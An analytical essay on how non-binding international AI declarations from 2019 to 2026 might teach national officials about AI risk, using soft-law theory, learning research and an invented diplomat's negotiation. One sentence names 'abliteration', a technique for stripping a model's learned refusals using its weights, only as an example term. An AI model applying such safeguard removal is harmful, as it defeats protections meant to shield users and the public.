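# How international declarations on emerging AI risks shape what national policymakers understand

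## What the declarations are and what understanding means

Since 2019, governments have endorsed more than a dozen joint statements about artificial intelligence. The statements describe what the technology may do, the harms that worry governments, and what states and companies ought to do. Hardly any of this is legally binding, so a government can usually ignore a statement it has endorsed without breaking the law.

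One argument supporters make for the declarations is that preparing them educates the officials involved. Diplomats and civil servants who had no reason to think about AI have to read a draft, ask specialists about it and work out what their country wants. Sceptics reply that officials can agree to two pages of general language without learning anything, and that most of the governments that sign already knew about the subject. Both accounts are plausible, and we cannot tell which is right from the list of signatories alone.

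"Declaration" here means any non-binding text that governments jointly endorse, whatever its title. Such a text may be called a statement, call to action, blueprint or communiqué, and one text can have two titles. The text that political leaders and company executives signed in Paris on 9 November 2026 is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) in the Government of the Netherlands' version and the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) in the version from the Élysée, the French president's office.

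### Soft law and treaties

Lawyers class these texts as soft law, meaning written international commitments, such as declarations, principles and codes, that are not legally binding. A treaty is a written agreement by which states intend to bind themselves under international law, and a state that breaks one is legally responsible to the other parties. Most treaties also need ratification, for which many countries require a vote in parliament and a check of existing statutes. A minister can endorse a declaration by letter without parliament ever seeing it, so legislators miss one occasion on which a treaty would have made them consider the subject.

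Non-binding declarations can be hard to tell from treaties. What separates them is whether the governments meant to bind themselves, and the verbs are a poor guide to that. The Paris signatories "commit" to many things, including strict compliance with safety standards, but none of it is law. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that works on codifying international law, has been trying to clarify the difference. *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, by its special rapporteur Forteau (2025), covers terminology, scope and the distinction from treaties. In June 2026, Fife (2026) presented five draft conclusions on behalf of the Commission's drafting committee. The legal research centre ICLRC says the aim is to help states distinguish the two kinds of agreement, not to turn one into the other.

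Governments choose the weaker instrument mostly because it takes less time and effort. Guruparan (2021), in *Influence of soft law grows in international governance*, notes that multilateral treaties typically take decades, while soft law is easier to agree on and adapt. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Soft law* makes the same case for emerging technologies in general, citing cybersecurity as a field where treaties demand too many resources to work well. Soft law is also open to participants that cannot be party to a treaty, such as companies. The Dutch list of Paris signatories includes nine companies and nine governments.

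Loose wording also lets rivals sign the same declaration. China and the United States are both listed in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), in which the signatories recognise that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances". Guruparan acknowledges that states can use soft law to avoid legal obligations on important subjects, and that informal rule-making can leave a patchwork of rules. Soft law can also become law over time if states come to treat its principles as obligations.

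### The declarations from 2019 to 2026

The table lists the main AI declarations by date. The counts for the OECD and G7 texts, the US-led military declaration and the 2025 Paris summit come from *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by the political scientist Natorski (2025). The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries, and REAIM is a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain.

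| Date | Declaration | Type | Endorsers | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | OECD Recommendation on AI (the OECD Principles) | Recommendation of an organisation | 47 by 2024 | General principles for trustworthy AI |
| Nov 2021 | UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | Recommendation of an organisation | All UNESCO member states | Ethics |
| Feb 2023 | REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | Summit text | About 60 | Military AI |
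| Feb 2023 | Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy | Open declaration led by the United States | 47 in 2023, 58 by the end of 2024 | Military AI |
| Oct 2023 | G7 Hiroshima Process principles and code of conduct | Principles and code | The G7; later a Friends Group of 54 states and the EU | Developers of advanced AI |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Summit text | 28 countries and the EU | Frontier AI safety |
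| Mar 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution led by the United States | UN resolution | Adopted without a vote | Safe AI for sustainable development |
| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Summit text | 10 countries and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Sept 2024 | REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | Summit text | About 60 | Military AI |
| Feb 2025 | Paris AI Action Summit statement | Summit text | More than 60 | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
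| Feb 2026 | REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña | Summit text | 35 | Military AI |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Summit text | 88 countries and organisations | Access to AI and its benefits |
| June 2026 | Pax Silica AI declaration | Declaration led by the United States | Nearly three dozen | Pro-growth AI policy |
| Sept 2026 | A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders' open call | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Testing and oversight of frontier AI |
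| Nov 2026 | Paris Declaration on AI safety and security | Joint text of governments and companies | 9 governments and 9 companies | Evaluation, accountability and incident reporting |

"Frontier AI" in several of these lines means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change from year to year.

Signatory counts vary by date because many declarations stay open after their launch. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) listed 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission on 21 September. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries. By 25 September, *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), in the Turkish-language outlet Perspektif, reported 26 countries, with the United States and China still absent.

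The Paris list changed just as quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society signatories. The next day's Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI and the civil society signatories. In the Dutch and French versions, the signatories want urgent results on transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification, but the Canadian version omits "verification". The Canadian page probably preserves a slightly earlier draft, which would mean the text was still changing very late.

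The declarations also differ in what they recommend. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that signatories of the Pax Silica text commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. Three months later, the leaders behind the Call asked for mandatory testing before deployment. What officials learn from declarations, if anything, presumably depends on who issued them.

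### Which instruments are binding, and on whom

Two binding international instruments on AI matter for the comparison. The first is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. (The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union.) When Albania signed on 15 June 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) put the number of signatories at 21. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*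 lists no date of entry into force for the EU, and shows that Canada, Israel and Japan have signed but not ratified.

The second is the EU AI Act, a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states and also covers foreign companies that sell in the EU. It sorts AI systems by risk. The Norwegian government's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* dates the EU's ban on systems that pose unacceptable risks, such as those that manipulate people, to 2 February 2025. High-risk systems face strict requirements, and others only a duty to tell users that they are dealing with AI. Norway is outside the EU, but Havtil's *EU AI collaboration under the spotlight in Norway* describes the Act as set to become Norwegian law too. Both instruments exclude national defence, so neither contains a binding counterpart to the military declarations.

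The period "before binding treaties" therefore ends at different times for different governments. For France and Spain it ended, at least in part, in February 2025. A new AI office created in Madrid after that may be a result of the AI Act and not of any summit. Australia, Brazil, China, India and Kenya all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but the Dutch register does not list any of them as signatories to the convention. For them, the declarations are still most of what exists at the international level.

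### How governments make a declaration

The process varies between declarations, but Natorski, who attended REAIM summits and interviewed officials, finds a common pattern. Companies, academics and civil society can take part in an informal first stage. States then negotiate among themselves, often in private, and they have the final say throughout.

The host starts with a zero draft, the first full text that it circulates for comment. A small team in its foreign or digital ministry usually writes it, and these officials have the most to learn. They need to know what specialists regard as established and what other governments have already accepted elsewhere, because agreed language saves weeks of argument. They also have to guess which words an important invitee will refuse. At the OECD, a group of experts from government, industry, trade unions and academia drafted the first input, and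 the South Korean chair steered the debate towards a text that the United States could accept. The drafters there learned about the US position as well as about AI.

Host governments consult others while a declaration is being drafted. South Korea held regional meetings of state representatives before the second REAIM summit, and a minister told the UK Parliament that the British government had collected views from hundreds of stakeholders before Bletchley. Diplomats in embassies and missions, most of them generalists, report home what the host proposes and why it might matter. They need only a working knowledge of the subject to do this.

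In the capital, the draft goes to the file-holder, the official responsible for the subject at the time. Outside the host's team, this official is the person most likely to learn about AI from a declaration. Commenting line by line on the Bletchley text in 2023 would have required some idea of what frontier models could do, why the drafters put deliberate misuse and loss of control side by side, and whether the official's own country had anyone able to test a model. A file-holder in a large government can ask specialists, but one in a small government may also cover telecoms and cybercrime, and is free to reply "no comments".

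The file-holder then sends the draft for clearance to the other ministries (defence, justice, trade, research), the legal adviser and often the prime minister's office. Each has a narrower concern. The lawyers look for phrases that might create an obligation, the trade ministry for trouble with domestic companies, and the finance ministry for costs. Other officials could learn about the technology at this step, but they may not, because an official can clear a paragraph by comparing it with existing law and never ask how the technology works.

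Most of the text is usually fixed by the time of the summit. The Netherlands prepared and negotiated the first REAIM document before the meeting in The Hague, so few of the more than 2,000 delegates can have contributed to it. But states were still negotiating amendments to the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 text on digital cooperation, on the day it was approved. The ministers and leaders who adopt a text mainly need to know which phrases are in dispute and what the consequences of staying out would be. Natorski attributes the American and British refusal to sign in Paris in February 2025 to the words "inclusive and sustainable".

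A government can also endorse a declaration later, by publicly agreeing to its text. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit. A government that joins late cannot change the text, and its officials only have to establish that the government can accept it.

Endorsement can be very quick, too. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, invited Canada's Mark Carney by text message to join the plan behind the September Call. Carney accepted within ten minutes, which is too little time to clear a draft across ministries. He may already have had a settled position, since he was discussing AI regulation with the French president at around the same time, but in that case any learning came before the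 declaration.

### Four meanings of understanding

When people claim that declarations improve officials' understanding of AI risk, they can mean at least four different things.

The weakest form of understanding is issue awareness, which means that officials know a problem exists and that other governments are discussing it. One sign is that they start to mention it in public without prompting. According to a count that Natorski cites, two speakers mentioned AI in the UN General Assembly's annual debate, where each country gives a general speech, in 2017, and about 39 did in 2023. However, ChatGPT came out between those years, and the count cannot separate its influence from that of any declaration.

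Factual knowledge is a higher standard, which officials meet if they can say correctly how the technology works and what is known about its risks. The natural way to measure it is with test questions, ideally put to the same person before and after a negotiation. For example, developers acknowledge in the Paris text the risk of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's learned tendency to refuse harmful requests, which anyone with a copy of the model's weights can attempt. A test could ask the officials who cleared that sentence to explain the word.

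Risk belief is how likely or serious an official judges a given harm to be. A survey can measure it, for example by asking for the probability of a major AI-enabled cyberattack within five years. This kind of understanding can change without any change in factual knowledge. An official who spends three days among worried colleagues may come home worried through socialisation, which means adopting a group's views through contact with it, with or without evidence. Greater worry improves understanding only if the official's earlier estimate was too low.

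A government, rather than a person, has institutional capacity when it has a responsible office with trained staff and an agreed national position. Evidence of this capacity appears in an organisation chart or a budget. The British government launched its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, around the time of the Bletchley summit, and the declaration's signatories put "developing relevant public sector capability" on their shared agenda. But Britain hosted the summit and built its institute on its own initiative. An office that opened a year later in a country that had only attended would be stronger evidence of the declaration's influence.

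A country can have some of the four without the others. A foreign ministry may be well aware of an issue that none of its staff can explain, and a competent technical agency may have a minister who thinks the risks are exaggerated.

### From participation to policy

For a declaration to change national policy through understanding, someone who takes part in making it must first come to know or believe something new. That knowledge or belief must then spread to others in the government and cause policy to change.

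Natorski observes that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important international work on AI governance. A government that endorses a finished text has hardly taken part, but it is counted the same as any other endorser. Officials who did negotiate may have learned a lot about what other countries would refuse to accept and little about AI. Or they may already have been experts, since a government that takes the subject seriously tends to send someone who knows it.

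What one official learns can easily stay with that official. Diplomats change posts every few years, and their successors receive only the files. The ministry that negotiates is often not the one that regulates, and officials in a busy department have to fit in reading a summit report alongside that week's other work. Clearance reduces these problems somewhat, at least when the officials involved do more than sign off.

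Even a well-informed government may fail to turn its understanding into policy because it lacks money or staff, industry objects, or an election intervenes. Some governments adopt the wording of an international norm in a strategy document without changing what they do, which researchers call decoupling. These cases would be recorded as successes in a count of national strategies that echo a declaration.

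The opposite error is to credit a declaration with a policy that was coming anyway. Governments that are already informed or active are the most likely to sign, and this selection effect can make signing look far more influential than it is. Of the nine governments on the Dutch list for Paris, five (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had already backed the September Call at its launch. If those five now pass laws on frontier AI, it will be easy to attribute the laws to the Paris text, but that may well be wrong. Policy can also shape a declaration, as when a host writes its existing domestic programme into the zero draft and later cites the agreed text as the reason for continuing it.

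## How taking part in a negotiation could teach officials

Political scientists have disagreed for decades about what it means for a government to learn. In *Learning and foreign policy*, Levy (1994) called the subject a conceptual minefield, and Zaki finds in *Policy Learning* that many researchers still experience it as one. Under Levy's broad definition, people learn when observing and interpreting experience leads them to change a belief, hold it with more or less confidence, or develop a new skill or procedure. In *Adaptation and Learning in Conflict Management, Reduction, and Resolution*, Bar-Siman-Tov uses this definition to study how wars end.

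The beliefs officials form during a negotiation may be false. Levy counts incorrect learning as an important source of policy change, and an official could well return from a summit confident in a mistaken idea of what AI models can do.

### Kinds of learning

Levy's distinction between causal and diagnostic learning matters for declarations. Causal learning changes beliefs about cause and effect, such as whether testing a model before release prevents accidents. Diagnostic learning changes beliefs about the situation and the other parties, such as what a rival government wants. Diplomats pick up diagnostic knowledge in negotiations on any subject.

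The political scientist Joseph Nye made a different distinction, between simple and complex learning, in work on how the United States and the Soviet Union learned to live with nuclear weapons. In simple learning, as Bar-Siman-Tov quotes him, a government adapts its means "without altering deeper goals". In complex learning the goals change too. For example, a ministry that wants a domestic AI industry shows simple learning if it introduces safety tests because foreign customers trust tested products. It would show complex learning if it came to regard preventing AI accidents abroad as one of its own aims and accepted some loss to its industry for it. Bar-Siman-Tov notes that most scholars think complex learning is rare, and a few weeks of drafting seems unlikely to cause it.

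Knopf, who also works on nuclear learning, asks whether groups can learn or only individuals. He thinks the best concept of learning depends on the analyst's purpose, but that anyone who wants to reduce the chance of nuclear war should ask whether countries have learned something in common. The same probably applies to AI risks that cross borders, because officials could each leave a negotiation better informed and still hold incompatible views of the problem.

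Levy also warns against inferring learning from a policy change, or a policy change from learning. In Bar-Siman-Tov's adaptation of his sequence, experience must first change a decision-maker's beliefs. The decision-maker must then conclude that the government needs a different policy to reach its objectives, overcome the obstacles to adopting one, and find enough institutional and political support to carry it out. The process can stop at any of these points. *When does policy learning lead to policy change?* describes four pathways. In two of them, beliefs change but policy does not. In a third, policy changes, but not in line with the new beliefs and preferences. *Policy learning and policy change* also counts it as learning when new information makes officials more certain of what they already thought.

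Policy can also change without anyone learning anything, for example when a new party wins office or a large trading partner demands a rule. Bar-Siman-Tov calls it adaptation when a government changes its behaviour in response to events but keeps its basic beliefs. Whether a country passes an AI law is therefore poor evidence of whether anyone there learned from a declaration.

### Preparing a national position

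An invented example shows where officials could learn during a negotiation. Dana Vesk is a diplomat in the foreign ministry of a country of two million people, where she covers telecommunications, sanctions and all digital issues. She receives a three-page zero draft of a declaration on frontier AI, with comments due in three weeks. In paragraph 6, governments undertake to "ensure the safety of frontier models through testing before deployment".

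Vesk's country has no position on this. To write one, she has to find out who in the government could test a model, whether any local company builds one, and what existing law requires. She emails four ministries. Two do not answer, and one asks what a frontier model is. The cybersecurity agency puts her in touch with an engineer who once tested a chatbot for the tax office.

Vesk has already learned something, though she has not yet met a foreign delegate. *Learning in International Negotiations* (Feist, 2017) reviews a study in which the trade scholar Robert Wolfe argues that negotiators in Geneva "cannot bargain what they do not understand". Even a purely self-interested government has a reason to get the facts right before it decides what to ask for. *Arguing and Bargaining in Multilateral Negotiations* (Ulbert, Risse and Müller, 2004) takes this point from earlier German work on rational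 choice, the theory that actors pursue their interests by calculation.

Dated documents would confirm or refute this mechanism fairly easily. If officials learn by preparing, the first position paper and the first meeting between ministries should come after the zero draft arrives and before the deadline. Vesk should also do better on a test of factual knowledge before she travels than she did on the Monday. If she writes "no comments" and moves on to sanctions, she has not learned anything through this mechanism.

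A government that prepared carefully but refused to sign would have learned just as much from the preparation as one that signed, while a late endorser would have skipped most of it. So if officials learn from declarations mainly by preparing for the negotiations, a list of governments that sent comments would be more useful to study than a list of endorsers, though hosts rarely publish one.

### Contact with experts

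Vesk's engineer belongs to what Peter Haas (1992) called an epistemic community, a network of specialists whose knowledge policymakers accept as authoritative. Dunlop (2011) explains that Haas designed the idea for decisions that involve technical complexity and uncertainty. Officials who do not understand a problem turn to specialists, who explain cause and effect. The specialists can then help a government frame the issue for debate, propose policies, choose which points to negotiate and identify its interests, which may include goals it did not recognise at the start.

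In the example, the engineer tells Vesk that paragraph 6 overstates what testing can do. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but if testers fail to get a dangerous answer, they may just have asked badly, so testing cannot "ensure" safety. Vesk did not know this, and it is the kind of causal knowledge Haas had in mind. She proposes "assess and reduce risks" instead.

A good sign of this mechanism would be that Vesk can explain the change in her own words months later, and that her country's position moved toward the advice after the conversation. If she repeats something the engineer got wrong, we can also be fairly sure that she learned it from the engineer.

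The conversation could easily have gone worse. Bjola and Kornprobst (2025) point out in *Studying Tech Diplomacy* that diplomats train as generalists while software developers have narrow, technical expertise, and that no one should assume they can talk meaningfully to each other. More than two dozen countries, though not Vesk's, have appointed technology diplomats since Denmark began the practice in 2017, partly to close this gap.

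Ulbert and colleagues observed that policymakers facing uncertainty often turned to experts, but that commissioning a study could be a substitute for acting. When experts did persuade, it mattered a great deal that listeners saw them as neutral or as committed to a legitimate cause. This is a problem for AI policy, because many of the people who know most about frontier models work for companies that sell them.

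Research on epistemic communities is also narrower than its reputation suggests. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most of it examines groups of scientists and single cases. A single case can show that specialists influenced a negotiation, but not how often they try and fail.

### Arguing over wording

Three weeks later, Vesk and 30 other delegates are negotiating paragraph 6. A delegate from a large country wants to keep the word "ensure", and a delegate from another country wants to delete "before deployment". Vesk explains why tests cannot ensure safety, and the chair reminds everyone that an earlier declaration used "assess".

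Whether anyone learns from this exchange depends on whether the participants are arguing or bargaining. The political scientist Thomas Risse defines arguing as giving reasons and possibly yielding to a better one, and bargaining as trading demands, promises and threats. Ulbert and colleagues describe bargaining as involving two parties, each looking only at what the other can offer or withhold, whereas arguing adds a third, an outside authority to which both appeal, such as an earlier treaty, scientific evidence or an audience whose consent they need. Vesk appealed to evidence about testing, and the chair appealed to an earlier text. If the large country gives up the word "ensure" in return for a paragraph on computing power, it has bargained, and its delegates' beliefs may not have changed.

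Real negotiators nearly always mix the two. Ulbert and colleagues rarely found either in pure form in talks on land mines, child labour, the International Criminal Court, nuclear non-proliferation, trade and development, and climate change. They also gave up trying to judge whether negotiators were sincere, because they could not tell from what people said, and decided that sincerity mattered less than they had assumed. A delegate with purely strategic motives still has to give reasons and answer objections to have any influence, and can end up bound by an argument first made for show. Risse calls this argumentative entrapment.

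The clearest successes came when someone introduced new knowledge about causes. Governments had defended land mines as militarily useful until a study by the International Committee of the Red Cross found them only modestly useful. Officials at the International Labour Organization (ILO) had long treated child labour as a result of poverty, and progress became possible after the ILO's own staff showed that child labour also prolonged poverty. In these two cases and the case of the International Criminal Court, important governments changed what they wanted.

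These results suggest that negotiating a declaration could teach officials, but all three negotiations produced treaties, and governments argue harder over words that will bind them. The researchers also had verbatim records for only some of the talks, and many interviewees had trouble remembering who had argued what.

Ulbert and colleagues found that persuasion worked better when an issue was presented to fit principles the listeners already accepted, whatever they knew beforehand. They had expected roughly that people who knew little would be easier to persuade, but could not confirm it. Ignorance was neither necessary nor sufficient for persuasion. This is important for AI because it suggests that officials who know little about the technology will not necessarily be easy to persuade.

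Their method would work well for declarations too. They compared what the same government said before, during and after the talks, and looked for changes that power could not explain, such as a strong state moving towards a weak one's position. Nikolic's *In Search of Reasoned Consensus* (2014) lists similar signs from work by Risse and Mareike Kleine, one of which is that the parties give the same reasons for the result. By that test, Vesk persuaded the large country's delegates if they report at home that they dropped "ensure" because tests can miss dangerous abilities, but not if they report that they dropped it to get the computing paragraph.

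Researchers disagree about whether private meetings make persuasion easier. Jeffrey Checkel, a political scientist who works on European institutions, argues that people change their minds more readily in private, where they risk less by admitting it. Ulbert and colleagues found that private meetings helped negotiators with rigid instructions to think aloud, but that meetings in view of an interested public worked better for the International Criminal Court. States often negotiate AI declarations in private, which may make persuasion easier but also makes it harder to observe.

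### Socialisation among delegates

Vesk has dinner with the same eight people three nights in a row. By the third day she talks about "loss of control" as a normal concern, partly because everyone else at the table does, although nobody has shown her any new evidence for it.

Checkel describes several degrees of socialisation. Officials may follow a group's habits because they benefit from it, because their role seems to call for it, or because their colleagues have convinced them. Alastair Iain Johnston, who treats international institutions as social environments, distinguishes persuasion from social influence, in which people conform to gain status and approval or to avoid embarrassment. A delegate may therefore express the approved view during a negotiation while privately doubting it.

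An anonymous questionnaire could distinguish these possibilities. If Vesk has only conformed, her private answers will be the same as before she travelled. If she has absorbed the group's view without evidence, her belief about the risk will have moved towards the group's average while her factual knowledge has not changed. A shift that depends on how long she spent with the group, regardless of what was in the briefings, would also suggest this. If her view drifts back after a few months in the capital, the group's influence on her was weak.

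AI summits will probably socialise officials less than the literature on Europe would suggest. Rainer Eising, in a study that Feist discusses, found that governments changed their positions while negotiating the liberalisation of EU electricity markets, and he credited the EU's shared rules, norms and beliefs. Ulbert and colleagues found that arguments had more effect where negotiators already shared a dense set of rules. Officials in Brussels may see each other every week for years, whereas delegates to an AI summit may meet for a few days a year, and many will have changed jobs before the next one.

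### Repeated meetings and reporting

The invented declaration ends with a promise to meet again in a year and report on progress. Eleven months later, Vesk has to ask the same four ministries what they have done about paragraph 6. They have done nothing, and her minister does not want to tell 30 colleagues that, so the cybersecurity agency gets money for one post.

A reporting duty is the mechanism most likely to turn what Vesk learned into something her government knows. Janice Gross Stein, whom Bar-Siman-Tov quotes, wrote that learning "must be institutionalized in the central political agencies" before it can change foreign policy. A reporting duty helps because it produces a form, a deadline and a list of contacts, which Vesk's successor will inherit. It also lets other governments ask questions. A ministry that has to explain how it tests models will learn more from difficult follow-up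 questions than from the declaration.

If officials learn from reporting, their reports should become more specific over time, and their ministries should add staff or procedures between meetings and keep them when the responsible official changes. Submitting the same report each year would suggest that officials are not learning from the process.

Reports can also mislead the people who commission them. Levy cites Lloyd Etheredge's explanation that the US government failed to learn from the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba, because subordinates took a personal risk if they told the truth. The stakes for Vesk are much lower, but she too would rather call one new post a national testing programme, and non-binding texts seldom give anyone the power to check such claims.

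### Publicity at home

A campaign group in Vesk's capital reads paragraph 6 and asks the government when testing will begin. A newspaper repeats the question, and a member of parliament puts it to the minister for the economy, who has never heard of the declaration. The minister's staff call Vesk for a briefing.

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink call people who campaign for new standards of behaviour "norm entrepreneurs". In their account, these campaigners first persuade some governments to accept a standard, and once enough have done so, others follow, often because they want to look respectable. A declaration makes the campaigners' work easier because they can point out to a minister that the government has already agreed to testing, and no longer need to argue that it is a good idea.

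Most people who learn this way took no part in the negotiation. Ulbert and colleagues describe a two-level process in which negotiators who have changed their minds abroad must persuade their governments and publics, while campaigners try to change what negotiators ask for by persuading domestic audiences. They think this process needs a democracy with open public debate. Nikolic, who analysed data on 23 environmental regimes, concluded that weaker participants had more credibility in formal talks if they had already worked successfully outside them. A campaign group that has spent years on AI can probably do more with paragraph 6 than one that is new to the subject.

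Questions in parliament that quote the declaration, followed by a request for a briefing, would be good evidence that the declaration drove politicians' interest in testing. The evidence would be stronger if politicians in a similar country that did not endorse the text asked fewer questions about testing in the same months. If they asked just as many, something else was driving the interest, such as a new model or an accident.

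### Learning before committing

In her note to her minister, Vesk recommends endorsement. She writes that the country will have time to find out what testing costs before anyone asks it to make a binding commitment.

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal developed this idea into a general theory of why states choose soft law. They describe international agreements by how binding they are, how precise they are, and how much authority they give to a third party such as a court. States can soften an agreement in any of these respects. A binding and precise rule is risky for a government that cannot foresee its effects, because the government will have to obey the rule even if it proves useless or harmful. A softer agreement lets states watch what happens, exchange information and commit later, when they know more. Abbott and Snidal count both new information and changed preferences as learning.

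The argument that soft law lets uncertain governments learn as they go suits AI well, since the models a treaty covered at signature might be obsolete by the time enough parliaments had ratified it. But it only explains why governments would choose a declaration, and they could choose one for this reason and still learn nothing. Abbott and Snidal also give other reasons for soft law, such as easier compromise and less intrusion on sovereignty, and any of these would produce the same declaration. Uncertain governments can also learn as they go under a binding treaty if it has a clause that lets them renegotiate it.

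Soft law may not lead to firmer rules. Shaffer and Pollack show in *Hard v. Soft Law* that hard and soft law often work against each other, and they criticise the literature for treating the two as alternatives or complements. A government that dislikes a binding rule can sponsor a soft text that conflicts with it, even if its officials understand the subject perfectly well.

If governments are learning before they commit themselves, declarations over several years should become more precise where evidence has accumulated, and governments should cite that evidence when they accept firmer duties. If every summit produces roughly the same text, the governments have either learned nothing or never intended to commit themselves.

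### Lessons as bargaining tools

Everything so far rests on the assumption that delegates are at least partly trying to get things right when they talk about evidence and experience. Feist thinks much of the research on learning goes wrong by assuming this.

Feist studied the Green Climate Fund, which channels money for climate projects to developing countries. Governments established it in 2010 and left its board to decide how it would work. Feist watched video recordings of four rounds of the board's negotiations, so he did not have to rely on participants' memories. The board members talked about lessons constantly. The Conference of the Parties, which the fund reports to, had instructed them to learn from existing funds, of which there were several.

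The board members disagreed completely about what the lessons were. A Swiss member told the board to borrow existing practices, because "best practice is out there". A South African member replied, in effect, that the fund existed to be different and to take risks. An Indonesian member did not want to copy the failures of other funds. These remarks reflected a conflict, mostly between developed and developing countries, over who would control the money and how. Feist concludes that the members used lessons strategically. Their governments had already signed the initial agreement, so they could no longer credibly threaten to walk out, and citing experience became another way to get what they wanted.

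Feist doubts that persuasion could have achieved much anyway, because delegates act for their governments and have little freedom to question their instructions. Even if a lesson changes what a delegate believes, it may not change the position the delegate has to defend. He also rejects the idea that all parties want an international institution to work well, since some may prefer a weak one.

The study is a serious challenge to the optimistic view of declarations, but it does not fully apply to them. The fund distributes billions of dollars, while an AI declaration usually offers little beyond prestige, so delegates have less reason to distort the evidence. Governments can also threaten not to sign a declaration until it is final. Feist's argument may therefore apply better to the follow-up meetings than to the drafting.

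In Vesk's negotiation, the delegate who wants to delete "before deployment" says that the history of nuclear power shows how early regulation kills an industry. He may believe it. The test is whether he also mentions nuclear power when it hurts his case, for example when the delegates discuss inspections. If he cites the lesson only where it helps him, he is using it as a tool. But Vesk, who knew nothing about the history of nuclear regulation, may still learn something from him, whatever his motives.

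### Selection and decoupling

The simplest alternative explanation to all the mechanisms is a selection effect, meaning that the governments that sign already cared about AI. Critics have long made a similar point about treaties, arguing that much international cooperation consists of promises to do what states would have done anyway. The endorsement record for the military AI declarations seems to fit this explanation, since governments' earlier positions predict who endorses.

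Selection effects also apply to individual officials. Suppose Vesk was assigned to the negotiation because she had taken an online course in machine learning. A researcher who interviewed her afterwards would find her well informed and might credit the summit. To rule this out, we would need to know what she knew beforehand and, ideally, how much an equally well-informed colleague who stayed at home learned over the same period. The best study design would have ministries choose between qualified officials at random, but few are likely to do so.

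Decoupling is a different problem, because it concerns what happens after a government has signed. Jonathan Crystal's work on trade in services, which Feist also reviews, describes something close to it. Crystal found that delegates from some of the world's poorest countries accepted liberal ideas about free trade in services because they needed foreign investment and thought that the right ideas would help to attract it. On a conventional account of learning, this would count as a change of mind.

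If Vesk's government publishes an AI strategy that repeats paragraph 6 but never tests a model, its strategy has decoupled from what it does. Vesk herself may still have learned a lot, and may even have written the strategy hoping that a later minister would fund it. Decoupling is therefore good evidence that policy has not changed, but weak evidence that officials' understanding has not. Selection also makes it harder to attribute either kind of change to the negotiation.

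### Vague wording

On the last evening, the chair replaces "ensure the safety of frontier models through testing before deployment" with "promote appropriate approaches to safety across the AI life cycle". Everyone can accept this. The large country takes it to mean testing, and the country that opposed early testing takes it to mean voluntary guidance. They do not discuss the difference because it is late and doing so would mean starting the negotiation again.

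Delegates learn from an argument over wording when they have to work out what a sentence would require and why someone objects. If they replace the disputed wording with a phrase that fits every position, they no longer have to do this, and they lose much of what they could have learned from the negotiating round. The new phrase also leaves officials at home with nothing to ask about, and makes it easy for a minister to report that existing policy already complies.

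According to Feist, governments also gave the Green Climate Fund an ambitious but vague mission, to "promote the paradigm shift" towards low-emission development, to avoid deadlock over details. The disagreements returned as soon as the board had to decide what to fund. So vague wording may delay learning rather than prevent it, provided that someone later has to apply it. The fund's board had to interpret the mission to spend its budget, but most declarations have neither a board nor a budget.

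Vesk may still have learned something from the negotiation. She and 30 others spent two days discussing whether tests can ensure safety before the chair intervened, but the final text does not show this. A researcher would need the earlier drafts. Delegates at least had the chance to learn if those drafts contain precise proposals and written objections. If the zero draft was already vague, they probably did not have that chance.

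### Telling the accounts apart

Several of the accounts can be true of the same negotiation, or even of the same official. The table pairs each mechanism with the rival explanation most easily mistaken for it. Measuring officials' beliefs before and after a negotiation would help tell the two apart in most rows, and dated documents would help in nearly all of them.

| Mechanism | Closest rival | Evidence for the mechanism | Evidence for the rival |
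|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing a national position | Selection: the government was already informed | The first position paper dates from after the zero draft, and the file-holder's factual knowledge improves before travelling | A position paper or responsible office predates the invitation |
| Contact with experts | Advice as a substitute for action | The position moves after the advice, and officials can explain why | Officials request the advice after settling the position, or do nothing with it |
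| Arguing over wording | Lessons as bargaining tools | A stronger government gives way to a weaker one, and both give the same reason | Delegates cite a lesson only where it helps them, or concede in return for something else |
| Socialisation among delegates | Outward conformity | Private risk beliefs move towards the group's, without any gain in factual knowledge | Public statements change but anonymous answers do not |
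| Repeated meetings and reporting | Decoupling | Staff, budgets or tests appear between meetings and outlast the file-holder | Reports repeat the declaration's wording while practice stays the same |
| Publicity at home | An outside event, such as a new model | Politicians quote the text and ask for briefings, more often than in similar countries that did not endorse it | Interest rises equally in countries that did not endorse it |
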